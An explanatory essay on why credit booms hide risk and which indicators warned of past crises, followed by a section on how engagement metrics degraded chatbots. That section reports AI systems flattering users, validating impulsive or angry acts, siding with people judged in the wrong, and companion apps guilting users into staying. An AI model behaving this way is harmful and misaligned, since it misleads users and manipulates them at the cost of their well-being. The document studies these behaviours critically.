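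The third explanation is that banks forget what they learned from past loan losses. Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, argued that loan officers learn most from a bust, when they find out which borrowers could not repay and which precautions failed. Over time, some of these officers retire or change jobs, and their replacements have never seen a loan portfolio collapse. The skills of those who stay also decline. The bank becomes worse at telling weak borrowers from strong ones, so it approves more of both.

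A bank's internal reviewers also have trouble catching such mistakes, because they judge loan officers largely by how many of their loans go bad, and in good years hardly any do. Regulators and investors likewise have few failures by which to judge the bank. Managers could impose stricter rules on everyone, but this would drive away good customers and make the bank look less profitable than its competitors.

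Berger and Udell tested the idea with more than 200,000 annual observations on US banks from 1980 to 2000. They dated each bank's last bust to the year in the past decade when its reserves for bad loans were highest relative to its lending. With each further year since the bust, business lending grew about half a percentage point faster. After five years, it was growing 2.65 points faster than just after the bust, compared with average growth of 6.5% a year. The pattern held in both business cycles, for banks of every size, and after controlling for everything that affected all banks in the same year. Interest rates on loans barely changed with time since the last bust, except at smaller banks. At the smallest banks, the margin over government bonds shrank by about a quarter of a percentage point over five years.

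This shows that banks lend more the longer they have gone without a bust, but it is less clear that forgetting is the reason. A bank that remembers the last bust but has become less afraid of the next one would produce the same figures, and Berger and Udell had no data on how long loan officers had worked at a bank or what they had lived through. They also used loan growth as their main sign of looser standards, an inference Keeton warned against. They did control for local and national growth and each bank's financial health, so ordinary demand and recovering capital are unlikely to explain all of the increase in lending.

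The three explanations can all be true, but they predict problems at different lenders. If Dell'Ariccia and Marquez are right, standards should fall most where many applicants are new to borrowing. The winner's curse predicts the worst losses at the banks that expand most aggressively, and fading memory predicts trouble at the banks that have gone longest without any. Shared credit records would help with the first problem but would do little for a bank whose staff no longer know what to look for in them.

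### Who borrowed the money

If lenders became more willing to take risks in the 2000s, credit should have grown fastest among people they had previously turned down. Mian and Sufi tested this in *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion* (2009) by comparing ZIP codes within the same county. Between 2002 and 2005, mortgage credit grew much faster in ZIP codes where an unusually large share of borrowers had been subprime in 1996, although incomes there were falling behind. According to the abstract reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, 2002 to 2005 was the only period in eighteen years when mortgage credit and income growth moved in opposite directions. When defaults surged in 2007, they rose most in the same ZIP codes.

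An earlier version of Mian and Sufi's paper also found that denial rates fell in ZIP codes where many people had previously been unable to get a mortgage, and that lenders there began to sell far more of their loans soon after making them. Keeton lacked evidence like this, so he could not rule out that banks in the 1990s had relaxed their standards because borrowers had become safer. Safer borrowers are an unlikely reason for loan growth in subprime ZIP codes, because relative incomes there were falling. A greater willingness to lend is the more natural explanation.

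Manuel Adelino, Antoinette Schoar and Felipe Severino disagreed. They pointed out that the average income in a ZIP code can differ from the income of the people who take out mortgages there. Few residents buy a home in any given year, and those who do may earn much more than their neighbours, especially in an area that is becoming fashionable. Using the incomes borrowers stated on their applications, they found that mortgage growth still went together with income growth. Mortgage lending had increased at all levels of income and credit score. Middle-income, high-income and prime borrowers also made up a much larger share of defaults in the crisis than before it. They concluded that buyers and lenders of every kind had expected house prices to keep rising, and that borrowers defaulted when prices fell.

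Foote, Loewenstein and Willen raised a separate objection in *Cross-Sectional Patterns of Mortgage Debt during the Housing Boom*. New mortgages add to debt, but people also pay off mortgages when they sell or refinance. If this happens more often in poorer areas too, a surge in new loans there need not raise those areas' share of total mortgage debt. Foote and colleagues looked at the total stock of mortgage debt and found that its distribution across incomes had hardly changed during the boom. Debt grew by similar percentages for rich and poor, so richer households, which had larger mortgages to start with, took on most of the new debt in dollars. If a household that owes $50,000 and one that owes $200,000 both increase their debt by half, the richer one accounts for $100,000 of the $125,000 they add.

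Mian and Sufi's reply concerned the income data. Equitable Growth's *Mortgage fraud, income growth, and credit supply* explains that the relationship between income growth and credit growth across ZIP codes depends on the source of the income figures. The relationship is negative with tax records, as Mian and Sufi had reported, but looks quite different with the incomes stated on mortgage applications. Mian and Sufi attribute the difference to fraud, arguing that applications overstated borrowers' incomes in the areas where credit grew fastest.

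The reply weakens the part of Adelino, Schoar and Severino's argument that relies on stated incomes, because people have much less reason to exaggerate their income to the tax authorities than to a lender. But some of the gap between incomes on loan applications and incomes in tax records may be real, since new buyers can earn more than existing residents and ZIP code tax averages don't separate the two groups. The reply largely doesn't address Foote and colleagues' objection, which is based on how much debt people held rather than what they wrote on their applications.

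Mian and Sufi found that subprime ZIP codes received an unusual surge of *new* loans and later had an unusual surge of defaults. That finding holds up in this dispute, but the broader claim that the boom mainly moved mortgage debt to the poor does not. New loans could surge in those areas without a matching rise in total debt if old loans there were also ending faster.

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues' results on lending standards also hold, because they do not depend on which income group held most of the debt. If borrowers overstated their incomes, true loan-to-income ratios were higher than the recorded ones, which would strengthen one of those results. Denial rates are harder to interpret, because overstated incomes make applicants look safer and more likely to be approved. But a lender that accepts such incomes without checking them has relaxed its underwriting, regardless of its written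 rules.

Mian and Sufi described mainly a mix effect, in which a growing share of new loans went to risky borrowers. Their critics described something closer to a rate effect, in which mortgages became riskier for all kinds of borrowers because everyone was counting on house prices that could not last. An analyst who tracked only the subprime share of lending would have seen the mix effect but missed the rate effect, and would have been surprised by how many defaults came from borrowers with good credit.

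## Which credit indicators gave early warning

As Keeton's state data showed, rapid growth can temporarily lower a lender's default rate, the share of its loans that go bad in a year, because new loans take time to go bad.

### Why default rates look good in a boom

Suppose a bank makes three-year loans, and 0% of the money lent defaults in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third. If the bank lends $100 million every year, it has $300 million outstanding and $6 million of defaults a year, a rate of 2.0%. If it starts doubling its lending every year, the rate drops. The bank may also relax its standards, so that its two newest vintages (all the loans made in one year) have default rates 50% higher, at 0%, 3% and 6%.

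| $ millions | Loans in third year | Loans in second year | Loans in first year | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lending | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 | 2.0% |
| Lending doubles each year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 8 | 1.14% |
| The same, with weaker standards | 100 | 200 | 400 | 10 | 1.43% |
| One year after growth stops | 200 | 400 | 400 | 24 | 2.4% |
| Two years after growth stops | 400 | 400 | 400 | 36 | 3.0% |

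Even with weaker standards, the growing bank reports a lower default rate than it did when it lent carefully. Once lending levels off at $400 million a year, the rate climbs to 3.0%, although the bank has not relaxed its standards further. If it stopped lending, the rate would be 4% after one year and 6% after two, because only old loans would be left. A bank with bad loans can therefore delay a rise in its default rate by continuing to grow. Growth similarly dilutes any rate in which the harm comes later than the activity, such as lawsuits per million chatbot conversations.

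This happened in the American market for high-yield or "junk" bonds, which are issued by companies with weak credit ratings. *Defaults of Original Issue High-Yield Convertible Bonds* (Rosengren 1992) explained that early studies found low default rates when they compared defaults with the value of all bonds outstanding, but the market was growing so fast that many of those bonds were too new to have failed. *Original Issue High Yield Bonds* (Asquith, Mullins and Wolff 1989) instead followed 741 bonds from their date of issue. By the end of 1988, 34% of those issued in 1977 and 1978 had defaulted.

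Low default rates helped to sell more junk bonds. *Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) relays the investor Seth Klarman's account that the financier Michael Milken marketed new junk bonds on the assumption that they would default as rarely as recent ones had.

### Vintage curves

The remedy is to follow each vintage separately. A vintage curve plots the share of a vintage that has defaulted by each age, so an analyst can compare loans made in 2005 and 2003 when each was a year old. In the example, the careful vintages have lost 0%, 2% and 6% of their value by the end of their first, second and third years, and the weaker ones 0%, 3% and 9%. The difference appears as soon as the first weak vintage completes its second year, when the bank's overall default rate is still 1.43%. But the newest vintage, which is then more than half of the bank's loans, has no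 defaults yet, so its curve can't show whether it is weaker.

*Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Demyanyk and Van Hemert, 2008) plots such curves for about half of all US subprime mortgages made between 2001 and 2007. It counts a loan as delinquent once a payment is at least 60 days late. The raw curves gave little warning. Loans made in 2003 had the lowest delinquency rates, and loans made in 2001, before most of the boom, had the third highest.

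A vintage can do well because its borrowers are sound or because the economy was kind to them. To separate the two, Demyanyk and Van Hemert modelled the odds that a loan in good standing would fall behind in a given month:

log odds = effect of the loan's age + effect of measured factors + effect of its vintage

The measured factors include the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, the interest rate, and changes in local house prices and unemployment after the loan was made. The vintage effect is whatever these factors leave unexplained, and Demyanyk and Van Hemert treat it as a measure of loan quality. The table shows their estimates as odds relative to loans made in 2001. Multiplying the first two figures in each row gives the third, apart from rounding.

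| Loans made in | Measured factors | Vintage effect | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2002 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 2003 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| 2004 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 0.70 |
| 2005 | 0.54 | 1.78 | 0.97 |
| 2006 | 0.94 | 1.91 | 1.79 |
| 2007 | 1.04 | 1.95 | 2.04 |

Loan quality worsened every year, though the decline from 2006 to 2007 was too small to be statistically significant. Loans made in 2004 still had 30% lower odds of falling behind than loans made in 2001, because favourable conditions more than offset the 64% increase in odds from the vintage effect.

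Demyanyk and Van Hemert emphasise rising house prices, which they say masked the riskiness of loans made from 2003 to 2005. The Cleveland Fed's *Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009) explains that homeowners could refinance even the worst mortgages in a rising market. A borrower who could not keep up with payments took out a new loan, and the old one counted as repaid. But Demyanyk and Van Hemert estimate that lower mortgage rates did more than twice as much as house prices to improve borrowers' odds between 2001 and 2004. House prices mattered most in the reversal from 2004 to 2006, when they accounted for nearly half of the deterioration in measured factors.

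An analyst could have seen the trend before the crisis. Demyanyk and Van Hemert repeated their analysis using only the data available at the end of 2005, and again found that each vintage of loans was worse than the one before. They did this after the crisis had begun, when it was easier to know what to adjust for, but they used ordinary loan records and public statistics.

The trend would have been much harder to see in the types of borrower. The average credit score of subprime borrowers rose from 601 in 2001 to 621 in 2005, which suggests that they were getting safer. Other characteristics got worse, as total borrowing against the house rose from 79% of its value to 86% in 2006 and the share of loans with full documentation fell from 77% to 62%. But these shifts were too small to explain the defaults that followed. Most of the decline in quality was a rate effect, because it happened among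 loans that looked alike on paper.

An overall delinquency rate can also hide a bad vintage when a market is shrinking. In August 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that serious delinquencies on fixed-rate subprime mortgages had been "fairly stable". This was true of fixed-rate loans as a whole, but those made in 2006 were doing unusually badly. Fixed-rate loans had fallen from 33% of new subprime mortgages in 2001 to 20% in 2006, so older loans made up a growing share of the total and masked the problems in newer ones.

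### Default models that stopped working

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that borrowers with the same credit score became riskier because of securitization. Lenders can use hard information, such as a credit score, and soft information that outsiders can't verify, such as a loan officer's impression that the borrower may soon lose her job. A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to spend time and money collecting soft information. A lender that sells them does not, because investors can base their price only on the hard information. As lenders sold more of their loans, more people with an acceptable score but an insecure job would have been approved.

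Interest rates fit this account. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates on new subprime loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, so lenders seem to have stopped using much of the other information they could have gathered.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006, and its errors grew over time. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, compared with a prediction of about 6%. Falling house prices can't explain that gap, because national prices were still higher at the end of those two years than at the start.

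For loans made in 2006, the model's prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low. Refitting it each year with newer loans reduced the error to 15.1 points. Adding the later path of house prices, which no forecaster could have known, reduced it to 6.1. House prices therefore account for more than half of the refitted model's error for 2006 loans, but a smaller share for 2005 loans, where adding them reduced the error only from 8.3 points to 4.9.

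Two further results support the explanation. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for loans with little documentation, where a lender's own enquiries matter most. When Rajan and colleagues used loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on poorly documented loans made in 1999, before incentives had changed much, the average error was close to zero. But they had no direct record of soft information, so they inferred its loss from the pattern of errors. Other changes in the same years, such as new kinds of borrower entering the market, could have contributed to the errors.

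Economists call this kind of failure the Lucas critique. A statistical relationship estimated under one set of incentives may not hold once the incentives change. In the published version of the study, Rajan and colleagues (2015) add that lenders gained an incentive to make loans that scored well on the characteristics reported to investors, even if unreported facts suggested a weaker borrower. Heavy reliance on the credit score therefore helped make it less informative. The rating agency Standard & Poor's corrected its model only in November 2007, when it raised predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

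### Measuring who borrows

Vintage curves and default models both need some borrowers to have failed already. Composition measures can give an earlier signal because they use only information about who is borrowing now. Greenwood and Hanson tested two of them on American companies. The simpler one uses credit ratings:

high-yield share = high-yield bonds issued ÷ all rated corporate bonds issued

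For the other, they estimated each company's probability of default from its debts and the value and volatility of its shares, and sorted companies into ten groups, or deciles, from safest to riskiest. They then compared the fifth of companies whose debt grew most relative to their assets with the fifth whose debt grew least or shrank:

issuer-quality measure = average risk decile of heavy borrowers − average risk decile of light borrowers

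A value of 1 means that heavy borrowers are on average one decile riskier. Despite the measure's name, a higher value means lower quality.

Greenwood and Hanson argue that cheap credit affects weak companies more than strong ones, since weak companies pay more for the risk that lenders take. A simplified version of their model shows why this could make composition a better signal than volume. Let *a* stand for reasons to borrow that all companies share, such as a promising new technology, and *c* for how cheap investors have made credit:

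debt growth of risky companies = a + 3c

debt growth of safe companies = a + c

Total growth is 2a + 4c, so it may be high because companies have good projects or because investors have become careless. The difference between the two groups is 2c, because the shared reasons cancel out. This is close to Keeton's distinction between demand and supply. In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because some reasons to borrow affect only risky companies.

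Greenwood and Hanson tested whether the measures predicted how much high-yield bonds earned compared with US government bonds of similar maturity. From 1962 to 2008, when issuer quality worsened by one standard deviation (about half a decile), this excess return was about 4.5 percentage points lower over the following year. Issuer quality explained 12% of the variation in these returns one year ahead and 29% over three years. Worse issuer quality also predicted higher default rates on high-yield bonds.

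In-sample fits like these often disappear when used to forecast. Greenwood and Hanson therefore repeated the forecasts using only data from earlier years. Compared with predicting the past average, using issuer quality reduced the squared error by 8% at one year, 17% at two and 11% at three. Most of the variation remains unexplained, though bond returns are hard to predict.

They also compared the composition of corporate borrowing with its volume as predictors of returns. Growth in total corporate debt predicted low returns on its own but added little once they included issuer quality. A one-standard-deviation rise in debt growth lowered returns over the next two years by 3.5 points among the safest fifth of companies and by 7.1 points among the riskiest fifth. When they included both groups in the same model, only debt growth among the riskiest fifth still predicted returns.

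Both measures can be misleading. The high-yield share peaked in 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, because safe companies had almost stopped issuing bonds. If safe issuance falls from $90 million to $10 million and risky issuance from $10 million to $5 million, the risky share rises from 10% to 33% even though risky borrowing has halved. Checking whether the numerator of such a share is also rising helps avoid false warnings.

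The issuer-quality measure avoids this problem, but it covers only companies. It rose in 2005–07, as it should have, but Greenwood and Hanson acknowledge that it probably understated the boom because so much of the bad lending was in mortgages.

### Volume and composition as predictors of crises

Investors in risky bonds can lose money without any bank failing, so a measure that predicts bond returns may not predict banking crises. The economists Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor made the best-known case that the volume of credit predicts crises. Using more than a century of data on developed countries, they found that rapid growth in bank credit strongly predicts financial crises, even without information on who was borrowing.

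Credit volume also produces many false alarms. Dell’Ariccia, Igan and colleagues (2012), in *Policies for Macrofinancial Stability*, looked for credit booms in 170 countries from as early as the 1960s to 2010. They counted a boom when the ratio of bank credit to GDP grew by more than 20% in a year, or by more than 10% if it was also far above its trend over the previous ten years. This rule uses only information available to regulators at the time. It identified 175 booms, and about one in three led to a banking crisis within three years of ending.

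The other two thirds were false alarms if the aim is only to predict banking crises, but many of those countries then grew slowly for years. A banking crisis, slow growth or both followed 121 of the 175 booms. In about 40% of booms, however, credit seems to have settled at a permanently higher level relative to GDP, which may help an economy grow. A regulator who had suppressed every boom would have prevented some useful lending.

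The composition of credit might help to tell dangerous booms from harmless ones. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested this by applying Greenwood and Hanson's issuer-quality measure to companies around the world. Like the American measure, their "riskiness of credit allocation" is the average risk of the companies in a country that borrow most, minus the average risk of those that borrow least. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report April 2018* (2018) presented four versions and found that riskiness rises when lending standards and financial conditions are looser.

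*The Riskiness of Credit Allocation and Financial Stability* (Brandão-Marques, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that riskier credit allocation in 55 countries between 1991 and 2016 predicted banking crises and a greater danger of very low growth two to three years ahead. In the journal version (Xie, Vandenbussche and colleagues, 2022), which covers 42 countries, the measure predicted episodes of financial stress one to three years ahead, even after controlling for the size of the credit expansion. Of two equally large credit booms, the one in which riskier companies do more of the borrowing is therefore more dangerous.

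This result is more modest than Greenwood and Hanson's because it allows that volume may matter too. It is also more relevant to early warning because it concerns the whole economy.

Related measures gave similar results. In *The Riskiness of Credit Origins*, Raddatz, Seneviratne and colleagues looked at lenders instead of borrowers. They found that very poor economic growth is more likely when riskier banks provide a larger share of credit, again after accounting for total credit growth. *The good, the bad, and the not-so-ugly of credit booms* found that booms were more likely to end in a banking crisis when they misallocated more capital among companies.

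Müller and Verner (2023) divided credit by sector. Total credit growth is the sum of growth in each sector:

change in total credit ÷ GDP = sum over all sectors of (change in sector's credit ÷ GDP)

Using data on 117 countries going back to 1940, Müller and Verner found that the risk from credit growth depended on which sectors borrowed. Growth in lending to sectors that serve mainly the domestic market, such as construction and real estate, predicted slower economic growth and financial crises. Growth in lending to sectors that compete internationally, such as manufacturing, did not carry the same risk and in some of their estimates preceded faster economic growth. A forecast based on lending volume misses this difference because it counts a dollar lent to a property developer the same as one lent to a car manufacturer.

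The sector results held when Müller and Verner left out the 2008 crisis, and when they looked at rich countries and emerging markets separately. The results also held when they controlled for borrower risk, based on Greenwood and Hanson's work. Sector and borrower risk therefore seem to provide different information. A property company with an excellent credit rating may still be dangerous if its rating depends on property prices that cheap credit has pushed up.

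### False alarms and small samples

The usefulness of a composition measure depends on its accuracy within booms. Suppose that 58 of the 175 booms were followed by a banking crisis, and that a composition test would flag 70% of these and 30% of the others (the accuracy figures are invented). The test would raise 76 alarms, of which 41 would be right. An alarm would then be correct 54% of the time, up from 33% for volume alone, but the test would miss 17 crises. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more crises.

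The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A modest increase in the capital banks must hold may be worthwhile even if the alarm is wrong half the time, but stopping a whole class of lending would need stronger evidence.

The evidence also contains fewer independent cases than the numbers of countries and years suggest. In 14 of the years since 1962, Greenwood and Hanson's measure forecast that high-yield bonds would do worse than government bonds over the next three years by a statistically significant margin, and they did so 13 times. But forecasts made in consecutive years cover mostly the same period, so a single slump can confirm several of them, and the data behind the measure contain only about half a dozen credit cycles. Similarly, many of the crises between 1991 and 2016 in the international studies came in 2008, when countries shared the same shock, so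 42 countries in that year provide far fewer than 42 separate tests.

Researchers also chose these measures after the most famous booms had ended. Greenwood and Hanson's results hold for several other definitions of a risky company, so it is less likely that they found one that worked by chance. But the subprime boom shows that a measure with a good record could still fail. By 2005, subprime borrowers' credit scores had been improving, while the vintage curves, adjusted for house prices and interest rates, had been getting worse every year.

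## How product decisions based on engagement can lower quality

Usage figures can mislead a chatbot company that uses them to choose between versions of a model, because a version that gives worse advice can attract more use than a better one. OpenAI released such a version to all ChatGPT users in April 2025.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers begin each update by training the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users'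 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that engineers created many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The engineers then compared these in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and records what they do. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

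As a final check, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH and thought it felt off. They found it too eager to keep conversations going and extravagant in its praise of users. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged it, but none of the tests required for launch measured it. The company had good test scores and a successful A/B test to weigh against the impressions of a few experts, and it released HH on April 25.

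Accounts differ on how clearly the testers objected. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, some staff noticed the problem, but their judgment counted for less than the measured results, much as loan officers' impressions counted for less once lenders sold their mortgages.

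Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model was also validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday, two days after the launch, the company had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an older version on Monday, which took about a day.

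OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but were harmful in combination. The new signal from user ratings tended to favour agreeable answers, and together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The decline in quality was visible with HH, which users rejected within a weekend. GG, the late March version that replaced it, may be a better example of a hidden decline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, counted GG among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, but OpenAI went back to it because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not show that GG raised the rate of such crises, since some would occur among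 hundreds of millions of users whatever the model. But a version that flatters people mildly, without provoking a backlash, could do harm for much longer than HH did.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. In August it switched the default model to GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also began reminding users in long sessions to take a break.

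Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who then ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can reach such a goal by making its product more useful or by making it harder to stop using, and the number of daily users doesn't show which it did.

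OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company tracks returning users because a return is a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. This inference is reasonable for most software and often for chatbots. HH is a counterexample, because users returned to it more often than to the alternatives.

### What an A/B test can miss

An A/B test detects changes in common events more reliably than changes in rare ones. Suppose a company gives each of two versions to 100,000 people for a week. If 60% of people with the old version come back the next day and 61% with the new one do, the gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. Suppose the new version also doubles the number of people it drives into a mental health crisis, from one in 100,000 to two. The test would record about one case with the old version and two with the new one, a difference that chance alone often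 produces. Among 800 million weekly users, the number ChatGPT had in late 2025, the same increase would mean 8,000 more people in crisis every week.

A company may not be counting crises when it evaluates a product change. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A week-long test would also miss slower harm, such as the gradual breakdown of a friendship.

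Frequent user actions, such as searches and ad clicks, can be misleading measures of quality. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a bug in a Bing experiment that showed some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, both of which would normally count as large improvements. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

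To see what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so a product change can affect only the other two factors, queries per session and sessions per user. More queries per session usually mean that people are struggling, while more sessions per user suggest that people found what they wanted and came back for something else.

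Suppose the average user has 8 sessions a month with 2.5 queries each, for a total of 20. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.75 increases the total to 22. An improvement that cuts queries per session to 2.2 and raises monthly sessions to 8.8 lowers the total to 19.4. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended judging changes mainly by sessions per user, which would favour the improvement.

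This remedy is less safe for a chatbot. It assumes that people return because of a need that arises outside the product. Someone looks up a train time because she has a train to catch, and the search engine doesn't change how often she travels. But a chatbot can create some of the need it serves. Someone who asks whether a friend's message was hostile may feel reassured for an hour and then ask again. If he stops discussing such things with other people, the chatbot becomes his only source of reassurance, and his sessions per user go up. HH would probably have passed Kohavi's test, since it brought people back more often.

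The heaviest users contribute most to sessions per user. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. But it does mean a company can't take frequent visits as a sign that a person is doing well.

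### Experiments on flattery and farewells

The HH episode shows that a sycophantic model can win an A/B test, but OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

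They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the people who got sycophantic replies differed from the others in the first and third experiments.

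| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

An ordinary A/B test would measure only the last two rows, and the sycophantic model does better on both. The harm falls partly on the other person in the conflict, who never rates the replies. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to that person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

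The experiments probably overstate how much people prefer flattery to good advice. In the live chats, the alternative to flattery was disapproval. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the non-sycophantic model was told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A tactful adviser who mentioned the other side's view might have done better. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their conflict, in which case the disapproving model gave the worse advice. This is less of a concern for the imagined conflicts, where forum readers had agreed that the poster was at fault. Participants also only said that they would return. The evidence about actual behaviour comes from HH and from Anthropic's finding that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgment.

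Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, use more direct ways to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user 200 times on each app, exchanging four pairs of messages before saying goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to make the user stay. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can evidently work without such pressure.

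To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye chosen from a short list. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
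|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protest that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Expected enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in about three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

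Judging by the last column, a company that tested these replies and monitored cancellations as well as time spent would probably drop the plea and the grabbed arm, which made people want to quit. It would keep the hint, which held people longest and had no measurable effect on their intention to quit. Monitoring cancellations would therefore leave in place manipulation that people don't mind or don't notice.

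A single hint takes less than a minute and a half of the user's time, which is hardly a serious harm. The participants were also paid, and they said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so people with somewhere to go might leave faster. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure well-being. Their results support the claim that time spent can rise without any added enjoyment more strongly than the claim that farewell messages harm people.

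### Training and selecting models for engagement

OpenAI used engagement to choose between finished versions, but Meta went further and trained models to increase it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, annotators chose the more engaging reply from each pair they were shown. Engineers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the chat model to write replies that the reward model scored highly. Meta tested the result on real users for a week, released it, and collected new conversations for the next round.

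Meta measured engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among people who used the product at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement. The largest gains for a single version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Depth can rise simply because the mix of users changes. Suppose half of a product's users send 20 messages a week and the other half send 2, for an average of 11. If a new version drives all the light users away, depth rises to 20, even though nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall, so the two figures together are much more informative than depth alone.

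The models also improved in ways users would probably welcome. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Unnecessary refusals in real users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. Engagement and quality can improve together, particularly when a model starts with obvious faults.

The rise in the share of replies with a positive tone, from about 45% to 60%, is harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues count it as an improvement, and it may well be one, but a more flattering model would also have a more positive tone. The main quality measures they list include refusals, preachiness and the use of emojis, but not sycophancy or users' well-being.

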